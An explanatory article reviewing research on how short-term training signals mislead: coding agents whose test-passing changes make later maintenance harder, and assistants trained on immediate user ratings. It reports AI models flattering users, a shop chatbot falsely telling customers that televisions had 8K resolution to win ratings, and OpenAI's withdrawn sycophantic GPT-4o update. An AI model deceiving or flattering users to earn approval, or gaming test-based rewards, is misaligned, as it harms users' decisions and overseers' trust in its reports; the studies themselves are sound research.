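When a coding agent adds a feature to a company's software, automatic tests show within minutes whether it works. The company then keeps the code for months or years, and each later change has to fit around it. If the code is tangled, those changes take longer and introduce more mistakes, even though the feature passed its tests. Software is therefore an unusually clear case of a good early result followed by a bad later one, and researchers can measure both.

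According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), rewards for fixing reported problems depend mainly on passing tests, so training gives a coding agent little reason to avoid making later maintenance harder.

### How a change can pass every test and cost more later

Technical debt is future work that a software change creates while meeting an immediate need. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with borrowing in 1992. A shortcut saves time now, as a loan provides money now, and the extra work it adds to each later change is like interest.

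Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to add a page with student prices. The agent can copy the existing price calculation into the new page in 20 minutes, or spend 60 minutes moving it into a function that both pages share. Both versions show the right prices and pass every test. When the sales tax changes, the copied version needs two edits and a check that they agree, which takes ten minutes longer than the single edit to the shared version. After four such changes the owner has lost the 40 minutes she saved, and she loses another ten with each further change.

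*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in a small Python library that reads schedules. An agent had to make the library work with Python 3, which had dropped some older names. The original developer had redefined those names once for the whole file, but the agent replaced them only in the function that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one. Later code in the project used the old names outside that function, so when the agent then had to add an unrelated option for weekdays, 8 of 10 tests failed on its version because the names were undefined.

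This case somewhat overstates the damage, because people wrote the later code for a file in which the old names still worked. A team building on the agent's version would probably have seen its new code crash at once and fixed it then. The team would still have had to do the work the agent skipped.

### Agents extending their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how code changes when agents keep adding to it. It has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. An agent builds a first version from scratch, then extends its own code to meet new requirements, without memory of the earlier conversation. In one problem, it writes a search tool for Python files and later has to support five more programming languages. The agent never sees the tests, and the requirements don't say how to organize the code.

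The researchers tracked how far complexity piles up in a few functions, which they call structural erosion. They give each function a mass of

C × √L,

where L is its number of lines and C is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through it. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with C above 10. For example, a program might have one large function with C = 12 and 36 lines (a mass of 72) and nine small ones with C = 4 and 16 lines (16 each). Its erosion is 72/216, or 33%. If the agent puts the next feature into the large function, which grows to C = 20 and 64 lines, erosion rises to 53%. If it writes two more small functions instead, erosion falls to 29%.

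A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded. The researchers applied both measures to 15 models and to the histories of 473 Python projects.

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Erosion added per step | 0.026 | 0.005 (median) |

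In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the model wrote nearly the same pair of branches for each of seven options. The comparison with people is loose because the agents were building new programs and added a feature at every step, whereas many of the human projects were mature and each step was one commit from a random sample.

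The agents' average cost per checkpoint also rose 2.2 times from the first checkpoint to the last, and the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. No model passed every test on any problem. But the later checkpoints require different features in a larger program, so they might have been harder even with well-organized code.

Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to compare agents and people on the same work. They have published their method and hypotheses but no results, so the title is a prediction. They will take problems that developers fixed before 2021, restore the code to its state before each fix, and have GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5 fix it again. The candidate set contains 628,000 problem reports from 450 open-source projects, from which they may take a sample. They will then compare how fast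 measures of debt grow from one release to the next, using

m = β₀ + β₁r + β₂a + β₃(r × a) + u + ε.

Here m is a measure such as duplication, r is the release number, a is 1 for agent code and 0 for human code, u allows for differences between projects, and ε is the remaining error. For a measure that rises with debt, a positive β₃ would mean debt grows faster in the agents' version.

The researchers will partly simulate this growth. The agent starts every fix from the developers' code, and the researchers add up the differences between the flaws it leaves and the flaws the developers left. If it leaves two more flaws than the developer on each of 50 fixes, the simulated total is 100 extra flaws. An agent working on its own earlier code might leave more flaws by repeating its mistakes, or fewer by cleaning some up, so the researchers call the result a first approximation.

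### The same task from two starting points

The most direct way to measure the damage is to give an agent the same later task twice, once on the developers' code and once on code that an agent has already changed. The task, agent and tests stay the same, so the task's difficulty affects both attempts equally. If Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the cost of the agent's earlier work is the average of

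Y(agent's code) − Y(developers' code).

Pan and colleagues gave agents three maintenance tasks in a row. A simple agent using GPT-5.6 Luna solved 49% of the first tasks and 51% of the third while working on its own code. On the developers' code, it solved 63% of the third tasks, so its own earlier changes had lowered its success rate by 12 percentage points. Comparing only its first and third scores on its own code would miss this drop because the third tasks were easier for it.

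The full experiment used 100 such sequences from 50 Python projects, with five agent systems and two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers first checked that the developers' own changes passed each sequence's tests in order. They obtained 1,996 pairs of attempts at second and third tasks.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New and earlier tests all pass, developers' code | New and earlier tests all pass, agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
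|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Agents solved fewer new tasks on their own code in all ten combinations of system and model. On the first task, where both attempts started from identical code, the own-code attempts did better, but by only 1.8 points. When an agent succeeded from both starting points, it used only about 3% more tokens on its own code.

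Nearly all the loss came from earlier mistakes that were still in the code. In one project, an agent had to add a way to read a list of changes from a string. The agent's code dropped the line endings when it split the text, and the task's tests failed. When the next task needed the same step, the agent found its earlier code and copied the mistake.

Some of this is unfinished work rather than a shortcut that saved time. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had made no valid change on the preceding task. The agents also couldn't run the tests they had failed, while a real codebase owner can usually let agents run the tests from earlier work.

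In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied only agent code that already worked. They removed the bodies of certain functions from existing projects and had an agent rewrite them. They kept a version only if it passed the tests of existing behavior and did not already solve the follow-on task. The same agent then attempted that task on both its own version and the human one. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent built on its own code rather than human code.

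| Task set | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Several of these differences amount to only one or two tasks, because the comparison covers the tasks for which all four models had a valid version, 32 in SWE-Bench Multilingual and 16 in FeatBench. Over all 406 tasks and four models, the average loss is about 5.5 points.

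Patel and colleagues examined the cases where only one of the two versions led to success. The complexity and length of the first change didn't predict which version it would be. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function handles bad input or errors, for example by filling in a default value where the human code would have stopped with an error. Such a change multiplied the odds that only the human version led to success by 1.83. Another model traced failures back through the code and attributed about 21% of them to behavioral differences in the agent's first version, but it could not connect most of the others to that version.

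### Why the studies differ

Pan and colleagues conclude that agent code is as good a starting point as human code once it passes the earlier tests. Patel and colleagues find that agent code is a worse starting point, even though theirs had also passed its tests. The size of the tasks explains much of this difference. SWE-Bench Pro accounts for nearly four-fifths of the failures that agent code added in Patel's experiment, and its follow-on tasks change about five files and eleven functions on average. In Pan's experiment, the typical change by a developer touched one file and 17 lines. Without SWE-Bench Pro, Patel's average loss is about 3 points, which is compatible with Pan's result for the new task alone, where the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 1.1.

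In Patel's experiment, the later task also depended more on the agent's earlier work, because it involved changes related to the functions the agent had just rewritten. In Pan's experiment, 55 of the 200 later tasks were unrelated to the earlier ones. The model matters too, since GLM 4.7 lost 13.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro and GPT-5 lost none. Some of that gap may be chance, because each model made only one attempt from each starting point.

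SlopCodeBench looks more alarming because it measures the structure of the code rather than how well a later agent can work with it. Neither paired study found that complexity predicted when agent code would make the next task fail. Erosion may still matter in larger programs, but these results give an owner little reason to treat rising erosion as a problem in itself.

The paired design also has limitations. Both studies end after two or three tasks, so they can't show maintenance problems that build up over years. The later tasks come from the developers' own history, so they may suit the developers' code better, and models may have seen that code in training. If human and agent code are equally hard to work with, the measured difference is zero, even though the owner has to deal with the difficulty in both cases. In both studies, an agent always does the later work, so neither measures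 any added difficulty for people.

Developers who rely on coding agents may have considerable trouble maintaining their code later. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who accept working code before they can explain it or safely change it, and calls the result comprehension debt. Some hand bugs back to an agent and rely on tests to check the repair, which keeps the software running but makes them more dependent on the agent each time.

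### When debt is worth taking on

A shortcut can be the right choice for code that won't last. In the earlier example, copying the price calculation saves 40 minutes and adds 10 minutes to each later price change. If prices change once a month, s is the chance that the program survives each month, and γ is the owner's monthly discount factor, the expected extra work is worth

10 × γs/(1 − γs) minutes today.

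With γ = 0.99, the shortcut adds about 10 minutes of expected discounted maintenance to a prototype that has a 50% chance of surviving each month, so it is worthwhile. For a program with a 99% chance, it adds about 492 minutes, or more than eight hours. The shortcut is worthwhile only if the monthly chance of survival is below about 81%.

Code that agents contribute to shared projects doesn't seem to be short-lived. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects and found that agent code was not modified sooner than human code. A later analysis, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), found that GitHub Copilot's lines were about a third less likely to be modified than human lines in the same projects. It found no clear difference for OpenAI Codex, Cursor or Claude Code. Survival doesn't prove quality, since developers may also leave code alone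 because they are afraid to change it. These projects also exclude throwaway scripts, for which the argument that agent code is short-lived is strongest.

Technical debt can also be rational if a future agent can repair it with little effort. The owner could then take every shortcut and order a clean-up when the extra work becomes a nuisance, perhaps from a better model than today's. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) add in *Metrics-in-the-Loop* that our ideas of clean code come from human readers and may not suit agents. Pan's study gives this argument some support, since agents used hardly any extra tokens on their own code when they succeeded.

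The evidence on repair is less encouraging. Pan's agents almost never fixed inherited failures, though nobody had asked them to. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested agents that were asked to refactor code, meaning to reorganize it without changing what it does. On one set of algorithms, recognized refactoring steps made up only 7% to 21% of the changes, depending on the model. The agents added more code than they removed and sometimes undid their own edits from earlier turns. Larger clean-ups are probably harder. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) reports that they often require coordinated changes to dozens of files, which current agents struggle to keep track of.

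An owner who changes models may also have more to review and test, because the new model may make larger edits to code that another model wrote. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) had five models write the same Rust functions and then edit one another's versions. The four open models tended to change more than necessary, and in 14 of 16 comparisons they made larger edits to another model's code than to their own, though only seven of the differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern.

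Maintainers may never make even a trivial repair if nobody notices the wasted effort. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) studied outdated lines in the files that tell agents how to work on a project. Agents followed an outdated test command almost every time, then found a way around it and finished the task. Each run wasted some effort, but maintainers looking at the success rate had no reason to investigate. Deleting the line solved the problem in all but one of 80 runs.

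An agent can also plan too far ahead when it writes code. In the search-tool problem, a design that can accommodate new languages saves work when the owner asks for five more. If she only ever searches Python files, the work of making the design flexible is wasted. The agent can't tell from the tests which will happen, so the owner should say how long she expects to keep the program and what she may want to add.

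### Attempts to reduce the debt

The simplest remedy is to ask the agent for better code. Orlanski and colleagues tried one prompt that listed bad habits to avoid and another that required the agent to plan before coding. With the list, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average. In most cases the code started out cleaner but then deteriorated about as fast as it did without the prompts.

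Repeated measurements of the code worked better than a prompt at the start. In an experiment by Chapados and colleagues, a program checked the code after each change and told the agent which of the functions it had just edited were too complex. A control group received equally frequent reminders without measurements. On SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Luna's erosion was 0.70 with the reminders and almost zero with the complexity reports, and it stayed low through every checkpoint. Erosion fell significantly for all four models.

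Much of this improvement came from dividing functions into smaller ones. A function with 15 yes-or-no branches has a complexity of 16. Splitting it into three functions with five branches each gives each a complexity of 6, so the measured erosion disappears even though every branch is still there. When the researchers merged single-use functions back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the difference on SlopCodeBench remained for three of the models. Total branching did fall by 14% to 21%, so some of the simplification was real.

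The reports had no clear effect on whether the final programs worked. When the researchers combined them with reports on untested lines, the share of hidden tests passed on SlopCodeBench changed by −1.7 points (interval −3.6 to +0.1), and another analysis suggested a small loss. The owner would be paying for cheaper changes later, but nobody has yet tested whether the simpler code provides them.

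As a more basic safeguard, Pan and colleagues recommend keeping the tests from every earlier task and running them after each change. Developers can build the same rule into training. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code with a reward that drops to zero if the agent breaks any test of existing behavior. The model improved on several separate sets of tasks. This penalty targets the failures that were so damaging in Pan's study, but it can't protect behavior that no test covers, such as the handling of unusual input.

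Other training methods reward qualities beyond passing tests. Zhong and colleagues multiplied a score for small edits by a score for working code, which halved the size of one small model's edits. Prompting for the smallest possible edit had not worked reliably. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) uses a second agent to rank the solutions that pass the tests and gives the better ones a higher reward. Compared with a pass-or-fail reward, this improved success later in training on one benchmark and reduced the number of turns.

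None of these rewards depends on a later task. An AI developer could add one that does by having a fixed agent attempt an undisclosed follow-on task on both the new code and the developers' version, then rewarding the agent being trained according to the difference in results. The signal would be weak for any single change. Distinguishing a 45% success rate from a 50% one takes about 1,600 attempts on each version, so training would have to average over many changes, and each change would require at least two extra runs.

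## Assistants trained on users' immediate ratings

The usual check on an assistant's advice is whether the user says she liked it, often within minutes of reading it. If she is choosing a course or deciding whether to change jobs, the consequences will take months to appear, so her rating can reflect only what she expects them to be. Training on such ratings rewards an assistant for raising her expectations as well as for improving her results.

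### How a rating sets the horizon

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and the assistant learns to write answers that this model scores highly. Nothing that happens after the rating affects the score, so the planning horizon is the end of the conversation.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the true value of advice as the discounted sum of how well things go for the user after the conversation, over a period long enough to include the consequences. The user can't observe that sum when she rates the advice, so she rates her forecast of it, which depends partly on what the assistant has just told her.

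Suppose honest advice about a course leads a user to a result worth 5, and she expects 5. If the assistant exaggerates the course's benefits, she makes a choice worth 3 but expects 8. Rating the advice immediately, she scores the exaggeration 3 points higher, although her result is 2 points worse.

An assistant can mislead users without intending to, because training makes highly rated answers more likely regardless of why users rated them highly. The problem is small when the user can check the answer immediately, as with a converted recipe, and grows when only the assistant has access to the facts.

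### Advice from a shop's chatbot

Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop to measure the effect. A chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three products, while the customer had to ask about the features. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, and the chatbots were smaller Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After visiting two shops, the customer said which chatbot's service it preferred, and these preferences became the training data.

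The researchers scored each purchase separately for true utility. Buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a product that meets the requirement scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If the requirement is 8K resolution and the two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

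In one conversation, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two did, while one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome said that none did. The honest answer would save the customer from a purchase worth −1, but it is less pleasant to hear.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. The table gives the final averages for the 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with ratings converted to the same −1 to 1 scale.

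| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| End of the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement. The average was less negative, at −0.51, with a training method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons instead of repeatedly generating and scoring new answers. Feedback given after the outcome raised the average to 0.18, which is only modestly better than the 0 a customer would have scored by ignoring the chatbot and buying nothing.

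The same divergence appeared when the 8-billion-parameter model recommended restaurants and online courses. Training only on shopping also changed the model's average score on a standard set of tests for made-up facts, from 0.44 to 0.43 with immediate feedback and to 0.50 with feedback after the outcome.

### Why a later rating changes the incentive

Ratings that people give after they have seen the result, or a simulation of it, are called hindsight feedback. Liang and colleagues produce them in four steps:

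1. The simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A world model, here a language model that predicts consequences, generates the outcome without using the chatbot's claims.
3. The customer learns whether the product meets the requirement, then gives feedback.
4. Training makes the better-rated behaviour more likely.

A false claim can still change the decision in step 1 but not the outcome in step 2. The customer who bought the television learns that it lacks 8K resolution before rating the chatbot, so the lie now lowers the rating.

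Liang and colleagues argue that this works even with an imperfect simulator, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. Suppose the simulator wrongly reports 10% of the time that an unsuitable television has 8K resolution. Customers who believed the chatbot's lie would then give an average rating of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, which is still worse than the 0 from an honest answer that leads to no purchase. Lying would earn a higher rating than honesty only if the simulator were wrong more than half the time. The experiment supports this argument, since the chatbot's own small model was a less accurate simulator but still brought utility above zero.

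The argument covers lies about a product better than it covers simulator errors that favour some products over others. If the simulator wrongly reported that every expensive television had 8K resolution, the chatbot could earn good ratings by steering customers to expensive ones, even though it would have no reason to alter the simulator's predictions. The simulator also has to work without the conversation in its prompt, or it may repeat the chatbot's claims.

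Hindsight from a simulation extends the horizon, but the horizon is still finite. Liang and colleagues prove that what happens after a simulation of N steps can change the comparison between two assistants by at most γᴺ⁺¹ of the full range of possible value. For a user with a weekly γ of 0.99, that limit is 95% after a four-week simulation and 59% after a year. Advice with slow effects may therefore need a very long simulation, and a language model's predictions are least reliable in long simulations. The shop example avoids this difficulty because one fact about the product determines the outcome.

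Customers can also learn too little from the outcome. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which the shop sold at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them. The customer bought it and found that it met the requirement, but didn't learn that the cheaper one did too. On the study's scale, the purchase was worth 0.81 instead of 1, and the feedback didn't reflect the loss. Showing customers the facts about every option would fix this, though people rarely learn these facts about options they didn't choose.

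### Ratings from real people

Liang and colleagues then tested two of their chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, as a measure of regret.

| Chatbot's training feedback | First rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret |
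|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, with the one that misled its customers slightly ahead. Their second ratings differed by more than a point. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility, so a company could not have found the problem by collecting more of them.

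The setting favoured hindsight, because participants spent about five minutes on imaginary purchases with one objective requirement, and the chatbots gave answers prepared in advance. Most of the training evidence also relies on a language model in place of the customer. The researchers checked this substitute in ten scenarios with 30 people each, and its choice of shop matched the majority's every time, but ten scenarios are few and a majority vote hides disagreement. The chatbots were far smaller than today's leading assistants, which also learn from many signals besides ratings. The −0.71 therefore reflects training solely for immediate approval when the customer can't check the facts, and isn't an estimate of how often commercial assistants mislead people.

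### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a similar problem with a deployed assistant. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

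In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believed that this and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

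An example with invented scores shows how a small change in weights could do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has 20%, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

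OpenAI's tests missed the change. The new model did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small user trial, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users' response was positive. The trial relied on approval ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It was not an independent check, because a model that had learned to win immediate approval was likely to do well on those measures.

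OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when user trials went well, and give more weight to its testers' judgment. It also planned an optional early testing phase. In the first account, OpenAI had promised to revise its feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The second account promises better user trials but includes no plan for measuring that satisfaction.

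The case is consistent with the theory but doesn't establish that the thumbs-up signal was the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, made several changes at once, and published no comparison with a version without the signal.

Evidence from another company suggests that approval buttons have this weakness more generally. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

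In about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached them on, often to partners or relatives, and many soon regretted it. One wrote, "it wasn't me". The analysis could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it, so it can't show how common such regret is.

### Following users for weeks

A developer can check whether approval lasts by having people use different versions of an assistant repeatedly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers steered the model's activations to make it more or less inclined to act like a friend, much as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did with patience.

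In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the more formal versions more. They never rated the friendlier versions as significantly more helpful. A developer who chose a model after one conversation would therefore overestimate its lasting appeal, but would still choose the version that people found more engaging a month later.

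People who used the friendlier versions showed more signs of attachment. They felt sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in having AI companions, but their emotional and social health was no better. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people who talked to a friendly version instead of a formal one, one additional person would come to want the model more while liking it less.

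Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery more directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version rated it higher for helpfulness and for making them feel understood, and they felt better after using it. But they ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

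The difference is small, and the researchers had planned that comparison as exploratory. People didn't spend less time with others, and their general emotional wellbeing was no worse. Still, the sycophantic version got higher session ratings while its users reported lower social satisfaction, so a company that collected only the ratings would have chosen it.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from AI models on five consecutive days. Some models had access to earlier sessions or details from a questionnaire, and others had no personal information. Repeated use had more effect than personal information on how competent, useful and close the AI seemed. A single-session test of either kind of model would miss the effect of repeated use.

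OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT when it released the sycophantic update, but it did not use those measurements when deciding whether to release a model. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports a trial with 981 people. Those who had personal conversations with the model were lonelier afterwards than those who had open-ended conversations, but less emotionally dependent on the model. The comparison adjusts for how long people used the model. Since the type of conversation may affect that time, the adjusted figures don't give the full effect of having personal conversations.

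Studies that follow people for longer often lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing. The researchers adjusted statistically for dropout, but they did not randomly assign users to seek companionship, so whatever led users to seek it may also have lowered their wellbeing.

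Later measurements can also favour the AI. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial of a wellbeing app for students, resilience rose among those who had the app and stayed steady among those who didn't. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) followed people for a month after one session with a chatbot that helped them reconsider their beliefs about a breakup. Their distress fell by an average of 9.8 points, compared with 7.3 in the control group.

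The breakup trial shows why hindsight ratings need a comparison group. The control group improved about three-quarters as much as the group that used the chatbot. A user asked a month later can't tell how she would have felt without the chatbot, so she may credit it with her whole recovery. Training on her answer would then reward the assistant mostly for improvement that would have come with time anyway.

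Most of these studies measure feelings and relationships, so they provide less evidence about whether the advice was good. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. When people act on advice this readily, developers have good reason to check how it turned out.

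### Who decides what a good outcome is

A serious objection to replacing immediate ratings with simulated outcomes is that the outcomes come from a model a developer chose, whereas a rating comes from the user herself, while she remembers the conversation, and requires no theory of what is good for her. This hardly matters when a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, because she has stated the requirement and the simulator only needs to show whether the television meets it. If she asks whether to leave her job, the simulator has to generate what happens to her income, friendships and mood, and determine which of these she hears about before she gives her rating.

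Even when the simulated user rates advice in hindsight, her rating can depend on when the developer chooses to stop the simulation. Two months after resigning, she may be short of money and regret taking the advice, but two years later she may have a better career and be grateful for it.

Rating in hindsight can also make an assistant give more weight to the long term than its user does. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day may get a lecture about habits instead, because an evening's comfort hardly affects a rating given a year later. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of assistant, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, which they could reasonably value for its own sake. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI risks disempowering users if it replaces their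 value judgments with its own, even to help them.

The objection is strongest against a simulator that scores outcomes by itself. In Liang and colleagues' method, the simulator supplies the facts and the customer judges them, although a language model also played the customer during training. Immediate ratings depend on the developer's choices too, since OpenAI decided how much weight to give the thumbs-up signal alongside its written rules for the model. A user's later judgment isn't fully independent of the assistant, because repeated use may have changed what she wants. But an immediate rating, while good evidence of how the conversation felt, is poor evidence about a fact the user couldn't check.

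Developers can reduce their influence over the outcome by asking real users instead of simulating them. An assistant could ask a random sample of users when they expect to know whether its advice worked, then ask them to rate it again on that date. The average drop between the two ratings would measure how far the assistant had raised expectations it couldn't meet. In the human study by Liang and colleagues, the drop was 1.09 points for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and almost zero for the other chatbot.

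If second ratings vary as much as they did in that study, detecting a difference of 0.3 points between two assistants would take roughly 300 replies for each. A service with millions of users could collect that many, but the comparison could mislead if the users who reply differ from those who don't. Users for whom the advice turned out badly may have stopped using the assistant, so the developer should also track how many users of each assistant don't reply.

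## Health apps that decide when to prompt a patient

A prompt from a health app can help a patient today but make next month's prompts less useful to her. The app can often detect within the hour whether the prompt worked, but the effect on later prompts takes longer to appear. If she gets several prompts a day, she may stop noticing them, which psychologists call habituation, or find them so annoying that she silences the app.

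Two research systems have had to weigh these effects. HeartSteps suggests short walks, and Oralytics encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Both use reinforcement learning to decide whether to send each prompt, and neither has enough data on any one patient to learn all the long-term effects.

### Assigning each prompt by chance

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a first trial with 37 inactive but healthy adults over 42 days. Five times a day, the app had a 30% chance of sending a walking suggestion. In a micro-randomized trial like this one, chance decides whether each prompt is sent, not just which group a person joins. Each person had up to 210 of these decisions, so even a small trial provides thousands of comparisons.

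The design can reveal a declining benefit because it compares times with and without a suggestion in each week. Suppose that in week one people take 300 steps in the half hour after a suggestion, and 250 in the same length of time when the app sends nothing. By week six the figures are 255 and 245. The benefit of a suggestion has fallen from 50 steps to 10, while walking without one has hardly changed. A researcher who looked only at the times with suggestions might attribute the fall from 300 to 255 to colder weather.

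In the HeartSteps trial, the effect of suggestions on walking weakened the longer people took part. After a period with many suggestions, new ones also tended to work less well, and people walked less. The team had this evidence of a delayed negative effect before it designed a learning algorithm.

The comparison becomes harder when an algorithm chooses the probabilities, because it sends more prompts when it expects them to work. Analysts correct for this by weighting each prompt by 1 divided by its probability, so a prompt that had a 10% chance of being sent counts ten times. The second version of HeartSteps kept the chance of a suggestion between 10% and 80%, which limited these weights and left some randomness to learn from.

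The measured effect also covers only how one prompt changed behavior over the next half hour, given how often the app had been sending prompts. It doesn't show whether months of prompts made people healthier, and it leaves out those who deleted the app in annoyance.

### The cost of one more suggestion

The second HeartSteps trial was designed to last 90 days and enroll people with slightly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, the app decided whether to send a suggestion, and the reward was the logarithm of the steps taken in the next 30 minutes. An algorithm that maximizes only this reward sends a suggestion whenever it predicts any immediate gain, and ignores the effect on later suggestions.

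Liao and colleagues track recent suggestions with a single number, the dosage X. At each decision the app multiplies X by 0.95, then adds 1 if it has sent anything since the last decision. It favours sending a suggestion when

expected benefit now > η(X), where η(X) = γ[H(X, 0) − H(X, 1)].

H is the discounted value of later walking if the app sends nothing (0) or a suggestion (1), so η is how much one more suggestion would reduce future walking. Because the benefit is uncertain, the app sends the suggestion with a probability equal to the estimated probability that the benefit exceeds η, kept between 10% and 80%.

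The team calculated H with a much simplified model of the future. It assumes that a suggestion affects later walking only through the dosage, and that the person's location, the weather and her availability do not depend on what the app sends. The app therefore has to learn only how walking depends on the dosage, a single number, instead of how every suggestion changes a person's whole situation. The app updates η each night from her own data and the results of the first trial.

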